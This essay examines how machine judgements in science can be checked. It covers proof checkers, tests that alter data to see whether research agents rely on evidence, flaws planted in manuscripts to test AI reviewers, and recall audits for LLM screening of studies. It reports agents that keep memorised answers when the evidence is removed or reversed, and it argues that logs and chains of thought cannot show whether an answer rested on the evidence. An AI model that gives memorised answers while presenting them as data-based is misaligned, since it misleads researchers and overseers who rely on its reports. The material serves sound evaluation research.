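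Many machine judgements look like proposals but are not fully checked. Suppose a model reads 5,000 abstracts for a literature review and suggests 200 for closer reading. A researcher reads the 200 and discards the irrelevant ones, so each inclusion has a justification that doesn't depend on the model. Nobody reads the other 4,800, so the model has in effect made the final decision to exclude them. Duede's argument does not cover those exclusions unless people check them too. Similarly, an editor can check the objections a reviewing tool raises, but doing so does not reveal the flaws it missed.

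Justification also has to be independent of discovery, which is easy to get wrong when proposals are cheap. If a research agent tries 100 false hypotheses on one dataset, and each has a 5% chance of passing the usual statistical test by luck, about five will pass. A researcher who sees only those five, and tests them again on the same data, will confirm all of them. She needs new data, or at least needs to know that there were 95 others. (Peters goes further than Duede and suggests that an opaque model's output could sometimes help to justify a claim, as speculation does when it links separate pieces of evidence. Even then, the pieces of evidence need support of their own.)

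### The four-colour theorem

Mathematics has the strictest form of independent justification, and mathematicians also argued about opacity in the 1970s. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions that share a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

They set out to show that no smallest map needing five colours could exist. They compiled a list of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that any such map must contain at least one of them. The computer then checked each arrangement and found that a map containing it could be replaced by a smaller one, and that a four-colouring of the smaller map could be turned into a four-colouring of the original. The supposed smallest exception would therefore need only four colours. The computer's part took more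 than a thousand hours, and no mathematician could have repeated it by hand.

In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a competent person can go through it and see that it works. Nobody can survey the computer's part of this proof, so people who accept the theorem do so partly because computers are usually dependable. Tymoczko considered this an empirical reason, like a physicist's confidence in an experiment.

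Tyler Burge took a different view in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), holding that people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have a reason for doubt, and that this entitlement can extend to what a computer prints out. Learning that a chip was faulty could remove the justification for believing a theorem, but it doesn't follow that the justification came from studying chips.

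Humphreys regrets that the early discussion got sidetracked by whether computers had introduced a new sense of "proof". Whichever philosopher is right, a mathematician in 1976 still had to wonder whether the program contained a mistake. Others dealt with this by redoing the work. In 1997 a second team published a simpler proof with 633 arrangements, also checked by computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a proof checker verified the whole argument, including the parts Appel and Haken had done by hand.

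### What a proof checker verifies

A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Somebody first has to write the theorem and its proof in a formal language, in which even "obvious" steps have to be explicit. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a small core program called the kernel then checks the proof and rejects it if any step does not follow. The kernel applies the same test whether the proof came from a professor, a language model or a random search.

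Formal proof checking answers much of the question that Durán and Formanek leave open. The model that found the proof can be completely opaque, because confidence in the theorem rests on a kernel small enough for specialists to read, and other people can write separate checkers to test the same proof. Readers still depend on the hardware and the specialists, but far less than they would depend on a model that gave an unexplained answer.

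The number of failed attempts doesn't matter either. A model that produces 999 broken proofs and one that passes has proved the theorem just as well as a mathematician who succeeds the first time. The research agent with its 100 hypotheses is different, because its failures affect how strongly its successes count as evidence.

A checker cannot establish that a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. Nobody has proved it. If somebody formalises it but writes "odd" instead of "prime", the statement becomes trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number, and the checker will accept a proof of a line or two. If the file is called "Goldbach", a careless reader might think that a famous problem has been solved. The error could also be in a definition several layers down,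 or in assumptions that contradict one another, from which anything can be proved. Users should also check the list of axioms, because Lean allows people to add new ones.

In Durán and Formanek's terms, a proof checker performs verification, but people still have to do a kind of validation by comparing the formal statement and its definitions with the theorem as mathematicians understand it. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, but it requires knowledge of the field.

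In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. Some include Lean proofs, so a mathematician can run the checker herself and then concentrate on the statements and definitions. OpenAI warns that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. As of 7 October, outside mathematicians have had time to study very little of the collection.

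Small error rates compound when results depend on one another. Suppose that each unformalised manuscript has a 95% chance of being correct and that errors are independent. If a mathematician builds on ten of them, the chance that all ten are correct is only about 60%. She could reasonably use them as suggestions about what to prove, as in Duede's argument, but she should not cite them as theorems until somebody has checked them.

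A correct proof may also give its readers less understanding than they wanted. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who compares AI tools to a helicopter that drops you off at the site, so you "miss all the benefits of the journey itself". Mathematicians learn techniques while they look for a proof, and they don't learn any from a checker's approval. This loss of understanding is no reason to doubt the theorem.

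### Novelty, importance and fair comparison

Outside mathematics, people can still check many machine judgements without knowing how they arose, although the checks are less complete.

| Machine output | Independent check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether the statement says what was meant |
| "The sample is 40 patients" | Read the manuscript | Whether 40 is too few |
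| A predicted protein structure | Determine the structure in a laboratory | Predictions for other proteins |
| A hypothesis about a treatment | Run a new trial | Whether it holds for other patients |
| "This result is not new" | Find the earlier paper | Whether the two results are really the same |
| "This result is important" | None at the time | Nearly everything |

A claim that a result is old is easier to check than a claim that it is new. If a model labels a result as old and cites a 2014 paper, an editor can look up that paper. No single paper can confirm that a result is new, because the claim is that no earlier paper contains it, so the editor can only search more thoroughly. Even a complete search would not settle every case, because researchers disagree about when a variation on an old method counts as a new one.

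Waiting doesn't settle questions of importance very well either. A journal could count citations after ten years, but it has to decide long before then, and people also cite papers because they are convenient, fashionable or wrong. The journal's decision may also affect the count, since papers in prominent journals get more readers. Researchers who test AI reviewers therefore usually compare them with human reviewers, who agree only moderately with one another. A model that matches the human reviewers has reproduced their opinions, including the faults, and nobody knows how often either is right.

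Durán and Formanek's approach is of little help here, because a process can only have a success rate if there is some way to tell success from failure. When participants complained about how the AAAI system judged novelty and importance, the organisers had no reference answers to show whether the participants or the system was right.

Koskinen's demand for a responsible person is strongest for judgements like these. Deciding that one question matters more than another depends partly on values, and somebody should be able to defend those values to people who don't share them. A reliability figure, even if one existed, could not justify those values. Peters's kind of responsibility, monitoring a tool for errors, is also hard to exercise if nobody agrees on what counts as an error.

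Fairness of comparison falls somewhere in between. The model's second objection in the editor's example was that the comparison with earlier work was thin. The editor can check which earlier treatments the manuscript discusses, whether the study gave them at standard doses, and whether it measured all the outcomes in the same way. She may find that the manuscript leaves out a treatment that most hospitals abandoned years ago. One specialist will think the omission is right, and another will want the treatment included because the older trials used it. Neither the model's objection nor a record of how the model produced it would settle that disagreement.

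## How can one test whether a judgement rests on the evidence?

An independent check can show that a verdict is right, but not that the system used the evidence to reach it. The system may have remembered the answer or ruled out the alternatives. This matters most when a new dataset contradicts the accepted view, because a system that answers from memory will repeat that view and appear to have confirmed it. Researchers can test for this by changing the evidence in a way that should alter the verdict, then running the system again. The hint test differs in that it adds a cue that should make no difference.

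### The deleted gene

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran such tests on research agents that analyse single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each cell. Most of their questions came from BAISBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about the conclusions of published studies. One question asks which gene was used to identify endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the official answer is PECAM1.

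Before editing anything, Zhang and Li chose how to calculate the answer from the data alone. For each of the four genes, they took the average activity in endothelial cells and subtracted the average in all other cells. PECAM1 had the largest difference in the original file. They then made three altered versions of the file and repeated the calculation on each to confirm that the edit had worked.

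| Version of the data | Edit | Correct response | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Null | Reorder cells and genes, rename cells and donors | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | Change the answer, or state that the data cannot decide | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a statement that the data cannot decide |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |

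Each of these two models ran three times on every version and gave the same answer each time. On the withdrawn version, Opus 5.5 wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". The inference is sensible enough, since the other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types. But anyone who cited PECAM1 as a finding from this dataset would be citing a gene it did not contain.

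Zhang and Li ran six agents a total of 16 times on each version. All 16 runs answered PECAM1 after the deletion, and only five switched to PAX7 after the swap. The benchmark scores answers against the original key, so all 16 runs got full marks after the deletion. After the swap, the 11 runs that ignored the new data got full marks and the five that followed the new data got none.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

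To summarise such results, Zhang and Li define evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA). Let E be the original data, W the withdrawn version and R the reversed version. Let a(E) be the agent's answer on E, and likewise for the others. If k is the official answer and k′ is the option that the reversed data support, then:

EGA = Pr[ a(E) = k, and (a(W) ≠ a(E) or the agent flags W), and a(R) = k′ ]

An answer therefore counts only if the agent is right on the original data, changes its answer or says the data are insufficient when the evidence is removed, and switches to the newly supported answer when the evidence is changed. On the PECAM1 question, accuracy is 16/16 but EGA is 3/16, because only Haiku's three runs passed all three parts. An agent that guessed at random among four options and never said the data were insufficient would pass about 5% of the time (1/4 × 3/4 × 1/4).

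The null version is a separate control and does not appear in the formula. It is needed because an agent whose answers change when only the order of the rows changes would look responsive to the evidence, even though the evidence is the same. Answers on the null version matched the original answers 98% of the time, the same rate as between two runs on the unchanged data.

The three Claude agents answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it, so having the data raised their accuracy by only 12 percentage points. Their EGA was 41%. When the evidence was withdrawn, they said in 35% of runs that the data could not settle the question, but in 84% of those runs they gave the official answer anyway. When the evidence was reversed, they gave the answer it supported in 61% of runs and kept the old answer in 30%.

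The agents ranked differently on EGA than on accuracy. Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly and had an EGA of 31%, while Haiku 4.5 answered 87% correctly and had an EGA of 56%. Part of Haiku's lead came from cases where it changed its answer when data was withdrawn but didn't mention that anything was missing. Under a stricter version of EGA, which requires the agent to say explicitly that data is missing, all six agents scored between 17% and 28%.

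These percentages rest on 18 questions from 13 studies. BAISBench has 193 questions, but a single calculation on the supplied data could settle only 22 of them, and for four of those the data did not support the official answer. With so few questions, the uncertainty is large. Opus 5.5 followed the reversed evidence in 59% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 80%. The gap between 95% and 41% is too wide to be due to chance, but the order of the agents could easily change with another 18 questions.

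### Hiding the names

An agent might ignore reversed data because it can't analyse them or because it already has an answer. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name in the data and text of ten questions with a meaningless identifier, such as G21386. The measurements stayed the same, but the agents could no longer use what they knew about the genes.

| Claude agents, ten questions | Names visible | Names hidden |
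|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |
| Evidence-grounded accuracy | 39% | 69% |

The agents were evidently able to do the analysis, but when names were visible, they often did not base their answers on it. Hiding the names also removes other clues that a biologist might use, so Zhang and Li present competition from prior knowledge as an important explanation, but not necessarily the only one. One question remained easy without data because the models recognised the study from its description.

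Hiding names helped less when the evidence was missing. Agents checked the three remaining genes, found that none fitted and chose the fourth, which earned them 52% of the marks, down from 79%. The multiple-choice format encourages this choice by elimination. When Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" to all 18 questions, agents' marks on withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%, and no agent chose the new option on intact data. Anyone who uses a model to sort studies or grade evidence could also let it answer that the data are insufficient.

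### When an agent should distrust the data

Following the reversed data may not always be correct. Suppose a biologist is 99.9% sure that PECAM1 marks endothelial cells, and believes that one file in 100 has its gene labels mixed up in a way that would produce this pattern. If a file points to PAX7, the odds are about ten to one that the labels are wrong and the textbook is right (0.999 × 0.01 against 0.001 × 0.99). The objection is stronger because the question asks which gene served as the marker, which a biologist could answer from general knowledge.

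Sonnet 5 reasoned in this way about another gene, RHO, which is normally active in the rod cells of the eye. In the reversed file, RHO was most active in cone cells. Sonnet wrote that the column looked mislabelled and answered "rods" based on known biology. A human analyst who did this might deserve praise, but the run fails the EGA test because, under its formula, only the new answer counts as correct on reversed data.

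Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict. They add that some of their reversals look biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, and that agents followed these only slightly more often (67%). Distrust of implausible data therefore explains some of the failures but probably not most of them. An agent that keeps its answer serves the reader well if it reports what the data show and explains why it doubts them, and badly if it doesn't mention the conflict. EGA scores both cases the same, so interpreting a low score requires reading the runs behind it.

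An agent can also trust evidence too readily. One that follows every file it receives has perfect evidence grounding, even if half of the files are corrupt. Zhang and Li accept that responding to evidence is necessary for good science but not sufficient.

### Two agents with the same log

Zhang and Li prove that, in general, even a careful reader cannot tell from the full log of the original run, without altered files, whether the answer rests on the evidence. For any such run, two agents could issue the same commands, receive the same results and write the same conclusion, yet act differently on other data. Given the reversed file, one would switch to PAX7 and the other would stay with PECAM1. Only the first agent's answer rests on the evidence, but both leave the same log on the original data, so anyone who grades that log has to give both the same grade and will be wrong about one of them.

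A longer log does not help, because either agent could have written the added text. The same applies to a chain of thought, a list of cited passages and the two paragraphs under the editor's 4. If OpenAI published all of its models' hidden reasoning, readers would learn a great deal, but they still could not deduce from one run that the answer would have changed if the evidence had.

The proof shows only what is possible. A reader who finds a correct analysis in the log, followed by the answer it supports, may still reasonably think that most agents with such a log would have changed their answers if the data had been different. The results on BAISBench are a reason for caution about that assumption. A log cannot establish that an answer depended on the evidence, but it can sometimes rule this out. If a complete log shows that the agent never opened the data file, the answer cannot have depended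 on the file, and no second run is necessary.

Code can partly get around this problem. If the log contains a short script that computes the answer, anyone can run it on altered data to see whether its output depends on the data. A reader who trusts the script then doesn't need to know whether the agent itself relied on the data.

Zhang and Li also asked language models to grade the logs. These judges were given the official answer, and when the data were reversed, they scored a run that followed the new evidence above one that ignored it only 12% of the time. This rose to 83% when the researchers told the judges that matching the official answer was not enough. The judges could do this because the logs of the reversed runs often showed a visible conflict between the measurements and the answer. On the original data, the answer a model remembers agrees with the measurements, so the logs contain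 no such conflict.

### Planted flaws in manuscripts

The same method works for peer review, with a manuscript in place of a dataset. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, started with 133 accepted papers on AI and language technology. They treated a paper's logic as a hierarchy in which methods produce results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support the main findings. A language model extracted this hierarchy from each paper and then broke one of its links.

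It did so in three ways, each in a separate copy of the paper. In some copies it overstated a finding, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause or by removing a condition. In others it added an claim to the conclusion that no experiment supported, such as "an even greater improvement of 7%" in a paper that had reported only a 5% gain in accuracy. In the rest it weakened a result so that the conclusion no longer followed, for example by changing a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. This produced 391 flawed papers.

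Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 copies with cosmetic changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences, minor language errors or a different layout. These copies serve the same purpose as Zhang and Li's null versions. Automatic reviews change whenever the input changes, so a flaw counts as having an effect only if it changes the review more than a cosmetic edit does.

The study compared each review with the review of the unaltered paper on three measures: the number of comments on the research logic, the share of positive statements and the overall score. A good reviewer should give a flawed paper more comments on its logic, less praise and a lower score. The systems included five general language models with simple instructions, one that divides reviewing into a tree of questions, and two trained on peer reviews. None responded significantly more to the flaws than to the cosmetic edits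 on any measure.

The effects are also small. Dycke and Gurevych divided the difference between the effects of the two kinds of edit by the usual variation among cosmetic edits, and averaged the result over the three measures. The most responsive system scored 0.126 and the least responsive 0.018. If cosmetic edits typically moved the score by one point, a broken argument moved it by roughly an eighth of a point more, even for the most responsive system. A simulated reviewer that the researchers had told about every flaw scored 1.702.

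The trouble was partly that the reviews were unstable. When a model compared the review of an original paper with the review of its cosmetic copy, the two shared between 27% and 57% of their combined points, depending on the system. Changing a paper from American to British spelling could have led to largely different criticisms.

The simulated reviewer shows that the measures can detect a reviewer who reports the flaws, but not that the flaws were easy to find. Three postgraduate researchers examined a sample with the edits highlighted and judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, but their agreement was weak (0.20, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce). A competent reviewer might not bother to mention some of these changes.

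Dycke and Gurevych did not ask people to review the altered papers. *STRICTA* (Dycke, Zečević and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, used counterfactuals to study how human reviewers reason. Dycke and Gurevych cite it for the finding that people benefit from AI help with steps that require a lot of background knowledge, and they suggest that people and models should write reviews together. That doesn't show whether people would have caught the flaws in the altered papers, and the *BMJ* reviewers who reported fewer than three of nine major planted errors are a reason not to assume that they would.

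### What newer systems catch

The general models in that experiment were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two from DeepSeek, all old by late 2026. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) tested newer systems on 115 of the same papers. Its reviewing agent keeps a structured list of claims to verify and questions to resolve, and uses it to decide which part of the paper to read next. The agent mentioned the planted flaw in 27% of its reviews. The best of the other systems mentioned it in 21%, although it used a model about 50 times larger, and two models trained on existing reviews mentioned it in 2% and 5%.

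These figures are not a direct update of the 2025 result, because Fang and colleagues counted mentions of the flaw and did not compare each review with a review of the original paper, where some of the same objections might have appeared. A language model decided what counted as a mention, and people who checked a sample found that about 12% of the mentions it accepted were wrong, for example when a review asked for a discussion of generalisability without identifying the unsupported claim. In other cases the agent had recorded the flaw in its list but left it out of the final review. All the systems ran on Qwen or similar open models, so the experiment does not show how the leading commercial models would do on these papers.

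Leading commercial models have done better on other planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, and two commercial reviewing tools caught 57 and 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged it. This resembles the withdrawn version of a dataset, and models seem worse at noticing what is missing from a paper than what is wrong in it.

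A system can also raise its catch rate by making more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many were correct. Litvak did not run the systems on the original papers, and he checked only some of the planted errors and matches by hand. His result shows that a strong model often mentions a planted error, but it does not measure how much the error changes the model's overall verdict.

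*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of long lists by making models choose between two designs. Each of its 1,858 items contains two versions of a proposed machine-learning experiment, one faithful to a published paper and one with a planted flaw. The median proposal has about 1,050 words, and the flaw changes about 2% of them. The model has to pick the sounder design twice, with the order swapped the second time, and gets credit only if it is right both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

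Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The older Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons, but right in both orders only 43% of the time. Swapping the order is another null edit, so this model's judgement often depended on something unrelated to the evidence. When models preferred the flawed design, they often did so because it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. One model wrote that a leak of information was preferable because the proposal disclosed it.

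A score of 77.9% may understate what Opus 5 can do. Ebadian and colleagues removed items that were easy for several models and estimate that only 86% of the remaining items are valid, so some apparent errors may be faults in the test. But comparing two designs when one is known to be worse is much easier than reviewing a single manuscript.

Researchers may worry that admitting a study's limitations will lower its rating from an AI reviewer. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested this on some of the newest models by comparing two altered versions of each of 21 papers, one without the limitations and negative results and one without a similar amount of background text. The versions without limitations and negative results ranked lower, by an average of 1.1 percentile points with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra and 1.4 with Claude Opus 5.5. Both differences are compatible with zero. This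 offers some reassurance to authors who report limitations, but 21 papers is a small sample.

### Papers that a model already knows

Published papers are convenient for such tests, but a model may remember them, as the agents remembered PECAM1. Given only the title, Opus 5.5 recognised 28 of 60 papers from ICLR 2026. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, stated in 11 reviews that it recognised the paper. It recommended accepting all 11, although the conference had rejected three and another had been withdrawn.

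If a model has memorised the original paper, a planted-flaw test could overstate or understate its ability as a critic. It may flag an altered number because it differs from the original, or it may be less critical because its training data showed that a conference accepted the paper. This is less of a problem with new manuscripts. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* found that Opus 5.5 recognised only two of 30 submissions to ICLR 2027. An editor who wants to know how a tool handles new work should therefore plant flaws in unpublished manuscripts that are not yet public, with their authors' permission.

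### Testing the editor's 4

Besides the copy with 400 patients, the editor would need a copy with only cosmetic changes and one that omits the sample size. If the average score is about 4 on the original and the cosmetic copy but 6 on the copy with 400 patients, the score responds to the evidence, and in the right direction. Nobody can say whether it should have risen to 6 or to 7, because no calculation gives the correct review score, whereas one can determine which gene is most active in endothelial cells.

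Even a clear result shows only how the model tends to behave, not why it gave the author's paper a 4. If the model gives a 4 in six of ten runs on the original and in two of ten runs on a version with 400 patients, then by the same arithmetic as for hints, the small sample was responsible for at least four of the six 4s. It may or may not have been responsible for the 4 the author received. And if the provider has since replaced the model, the test describes a different model from the one that scored her paper.

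The edits also have to be believable. A trial with 400 patients would have narrower confidence intervals, a different table of patient characteristics and probably more than one hospital. If the editor changes only the number, the manuscript becomes inconsistent, and a reviewer could rightly lower the score. Dycke and Gurevych's annotators judged about a fifth of the sampled edits to be larger than necessary. An edit can also be detectable from the file itself. While Zhang and Li were developing their test, an agent discovered a swap from a file name in the header of a compressed file, so they then rewrote every file, including the originals, in one standard form.

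Building these tests takes work. Zhang and Li built and verified each altered dataset by hand, which is one reason they have so few. Dycke and Gurevych's automatic method needed about two minutes per flawed paper, but roughly one edit in ten did no damage. Litvak's first set of errors was so obvious that the models found them too easily, and he had to start again. A journal could not do this for every submission, but it could build a set of altered manuscripts once, keep it private and use it to test each new version of its reviewing tool.

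Such a set would cover sample sizes, statistics and unsupported claims fairly well. The tool's judgement of novelty would be harder to test, because novelty depends on what other people have published. The editor would have to change the literature instead of the manuscript, for example by adding an invented earlier paper with the same result to the tool's search results. If the tool still called the manuscript original, she would know that it had not based that judgement on its search. To test the tool's judgement of importance, she would need an edit whose correct effect two editors would agree on, and it is hard to think of one.

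## How much human checking does machine sorting of studies need?

Testing a tool with planted flaws shows how it tends to behave. A team that has already used a tool to sort thousands of real studies also needs to know how many it sorted wrongly. The most direct way to find out is to have people sort some of those studies again.

The question comes up most often in systematic reviews, which use a repeatable method to gather and assess all the evidence on a topic. A database search may return 10,000 records, each with a title and an abstract. Reviewers first screen these records, excluding those that clearly don't meet their criteria. They then read the remaining papers in full, decide which studies to include, and extract data such as the number of patients and the size of the effect.

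*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* explains why screening seems to suit language models. The texts are short, the reviewers set the criteria in advance, and the answer is either include or exclude. A model also assesses each abstract separately, whereas a person's standards may shift over months of screening.

### What a missed study costs

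Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of relevant records that a screener keeps. Precision is the share of kept records that are relevant. If a search returns 100 relevant records, and a model keeps 400 records including 90 of the relevant ones, its recall is 90% and its precision is 22.5%. Because of the low precision, reviewers have to spend time reading and discarding 310 irrelevant records. The 10 relevant records that the model excluded are a more serious problem, since nobody will look at them again.

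Recall alone doesn't show how much the missed studies distort a review's result. Suppose ten trials of equal size have tested a drug for high blood pressure. Eight found that it lowers pressure by 5 points and two found no effect, so the average is 4. A model with a recall of 80% might miss two of the trials that found a benefit, and the average would fall to 3.75. If it instead missed the two that found no effect, perhaps because their abstracts mostly discuss side effects, the average would rise to 5 and the trials would appear to agree perfectly.

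### Recall in recent evaluations

Results vary a great deal between models and between reviews. *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews. Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the relevant records in every review, while Qwen 2.5 kept between 77% and 89%. Qwen also saved the most work, up to 99% of the screening in one review. A model that excludes more records saves more time but has more chances to exclude a relevant one.

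*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding* found a recall of 67.5% for Llama 3.3 and 80% for Llama 4 Scout, and concluded that neither should exclude records on its own. Godhwani and Benrimoh (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER*, tested models on two reviews and found poor recall in one. Adding a second model to criticise the first one's decisions made the confidence estimates much more accurate but improved recall only modestly. Training a model on the review itself may not be enough either. People using the model in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) would have had to read only 13.6% of the irrelevant records but would have missed 8.8% of the relevant ones.

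Recall also depends on what counts as relevant. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* used GPT-4o in a regularly updated review. GPT-4o kept every study that the human reviewers eventually included. But depending on the update, it kept 58% to 100% of the records that people had kept based on title and abstract. Both results can be true because human screeners keep many records that turn out not to qualify once somebody reads the full paper.

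A recall of 100% means little without the number of relevant records in the test. If there were 20 and the model found them all, its true recall could still be as low as 86%, because a model with that recall would find all 20 about 5% of the time. *Approaches in analyzing predictors of trial failure*, a review of research on why clinical trials fail, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to exclude records after a validation in which it reached 100% recall at each step. The model first excluded papers with clearly unrelated titles, then sorted the remaining abstracts into five levels of relevance. A person read the titles of records at levels 2 and 3 and the full abstracts at levels 4 and 5. The exclusion of all other records relied on the validation, so the number of relevant records in it matters as much as the 100% recall.

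People miss studies too. Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*, cite a randomised trial in which single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies. Several of the models above missed a smaller share on at least some reviews. Flemyng and colleagues suggest using AI as a second screener in rapid reviews, which often have only one screener. If the person misses 13% of relevant studies and the model catches nine out of ten of those, the review misses only 1.3%. If vague abstracts mislead both of them and the model catches only half, the review misses 6.5%.

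### When a check of 300 exclusions finds nothing

Suppose a model keeps 100 relevant records and excludes 9,500 others. Reviewers re-check 300 of the exclusions, chosen at random, and find none relevant. This doesn't show that the model missed nothing, because there could still be relevant records among the 9,200 exclusions they didn't check.

Let M be the number of relevant records among the 9,500. The check covers 300/9,500, or 3.16%, of the exclusions, so it has a 96.84% chance of leaving out any particular relevant record. The chance that it leaves out all of them is roughly:

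0.9684^M

This probability falls to 5% when M = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9684, or about 93. The exact calculation, which takes into account that no record is checked twice, gives an upper limit of 92 missing records at 95% confidence. Recall could therefore be as low as 100/(100 + 92), or 52%.

To show a recall of at least 95%, the reviewers have to rule out six missing records, because 100/105 is 95.2% and 100/106 is 94.3%. If they check n exclusions, the chance of leaving out all six is about (1 − n/9,500)^6. Setting this to 5% gives:

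n = 9,500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/6)) ≈ 3,700

They would have to re-check 39% of the exclusions without finding a single relevant record.

| Exclusions re-checked, none relevant | Relevant records that may still be missing | Lowest recall compatible with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 92 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 26 | 79% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 89% |
| 3,733 | 5 | 95% |

These figures are worst cases. Finding no relevant records in the check of 300 doesn't mean that 92 are missing, and someone with good evidence that the model performs well on similar reviews can reasonably expect far fewer. But that evidence has to come from reviews that really are similar, because recall ranged from 58% to 100% in the evaluations above. If the 300 had included one relevant record, the best estimate would be about 32 wrongly excluded records.

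The people who do the re-check also make mistakes. If they overlook 13% of the relevant records they read, as the single screeners did, the number of relevant records that may be missing rises from 92 to about 106, and recall could be as low as 49%.

Reviewers can find more mistakes per hour by re-reading the exclusions the model was least sure about, provided that it is wrong more often when it is less sure. This is worth doing, but reviewers learn little from it about the exclusions the model was sure of. A team could re-read all the borderline exclusions and check a random sample of the rest.

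### Checking extracted data

Auditing exclusions takes a lot of work because relevant records are so rare among them. Extracted data can be easier to audit. If people compare 149 randomly chosen values with the original papers and find no major errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate of major errors is below about 2%, since 0.98^149 is just under 5%. A review with 2,000 extracted values could still contain up to about 40 major errors.

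Evaluating extraction tools in general is harder. Thomas and Hair, in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, note that reference data take a long time to produce and that people often have to judge how serious each error is. Performance probably also differs between kinds of data. A tool that copies sample sizes correctly may still confuse six-month results with twelve-month ones.

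Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of health care, is testing AI tools on roughly 15 review updates in a project called CESAR. Flemyng's *Right tool, right job* sets out the rules for dropping a tool. CESAR drops a screening tool if its measured recall is below 80%, or if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. For extraction tools, the corresponding limits on sensitivity are 92% and 97%. CESAR also drops an extraction tool if more than 3% of its output contains major errors, and aims for no more than 2%.

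A screening tool can stay in the study under these rules without having shown a recall of 95%. If it keeps 18 of 20 relevant records, its measured recall is 90%, with a confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. It stays in because the upper limit of that interval is above 95%. This is a sensible way to decide which tools to test further, but a review team would need stronger evidence before letting such a tool exclude records unsupervised.

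### Correcting a count

Some researchers need only a proportion, not a complete list. Suppose someone wants to know what share of 10,000 abstracts report a randomised trial. A model labels 3,000 of them, or 30%, as reporting one. People then label 500 of the abstracts, chosen at random, and find that the model made 30 false positives and 10 false negatives. It overcounted by 20 in 500, or 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 26%.

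Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Its simplest formula is:

estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

Here f is the model's label (1 or 0) and y is the human label. The first sum covers all N = 10,000 abstracts, and the second covers the n = 500 that people checked. This gives 0.30 + (10 − 30)/500 = 0.26.

The uncertainty comes from the second sum. The difference y − f is −1 for 30 abstracts, +1 for 10 and 0 for the other 460, so its variance is 40/500 − 0.04² = 0.0784. The standard error is √(0.0784/500), or 0.0125. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 26% ± 2.5 percentage points.

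With the 500 human labels alone, the interval would extend about 3.8 points on either side of the estimate. The researcher would need about 1,200 human labels to match the precision she gets by combining those 500 with the model's labels. But the model's labels improve precision only if they are fairly accurate. If the model had made 75 errors of each kind in the sample, the interval would extend 4.8 points on either side, and she would get a more precise estimate by ignoring its labels.

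Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions, in which researchers study how labels vary with other factors. Every abstract must have a known chance of being checked by a human, here 1 in 20. Each error in the sample then stands for 20 errors in the whole set. In the simplest version, the corrected label for a checked abstract is f + 20 × (y − f), so a false positive becomes −19 and a false negative becomes 20. These values make no sense individually, but their average over all 10,000 abstracts is again 26%, and the researcher can use them in a regression. She can also check difficult abstracts more often if she adjusts the multiplier to match.

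Neither method shows which labels are wrong. In the example, the model probably made about 600 false positives and 200 false negatives, so it found about 2,400 of the 2,600 trials, a recall of 92%. Somebody who only needs the 26% figure can stop there, but a systematic reviewer still has to find the 200 trials the model missed.
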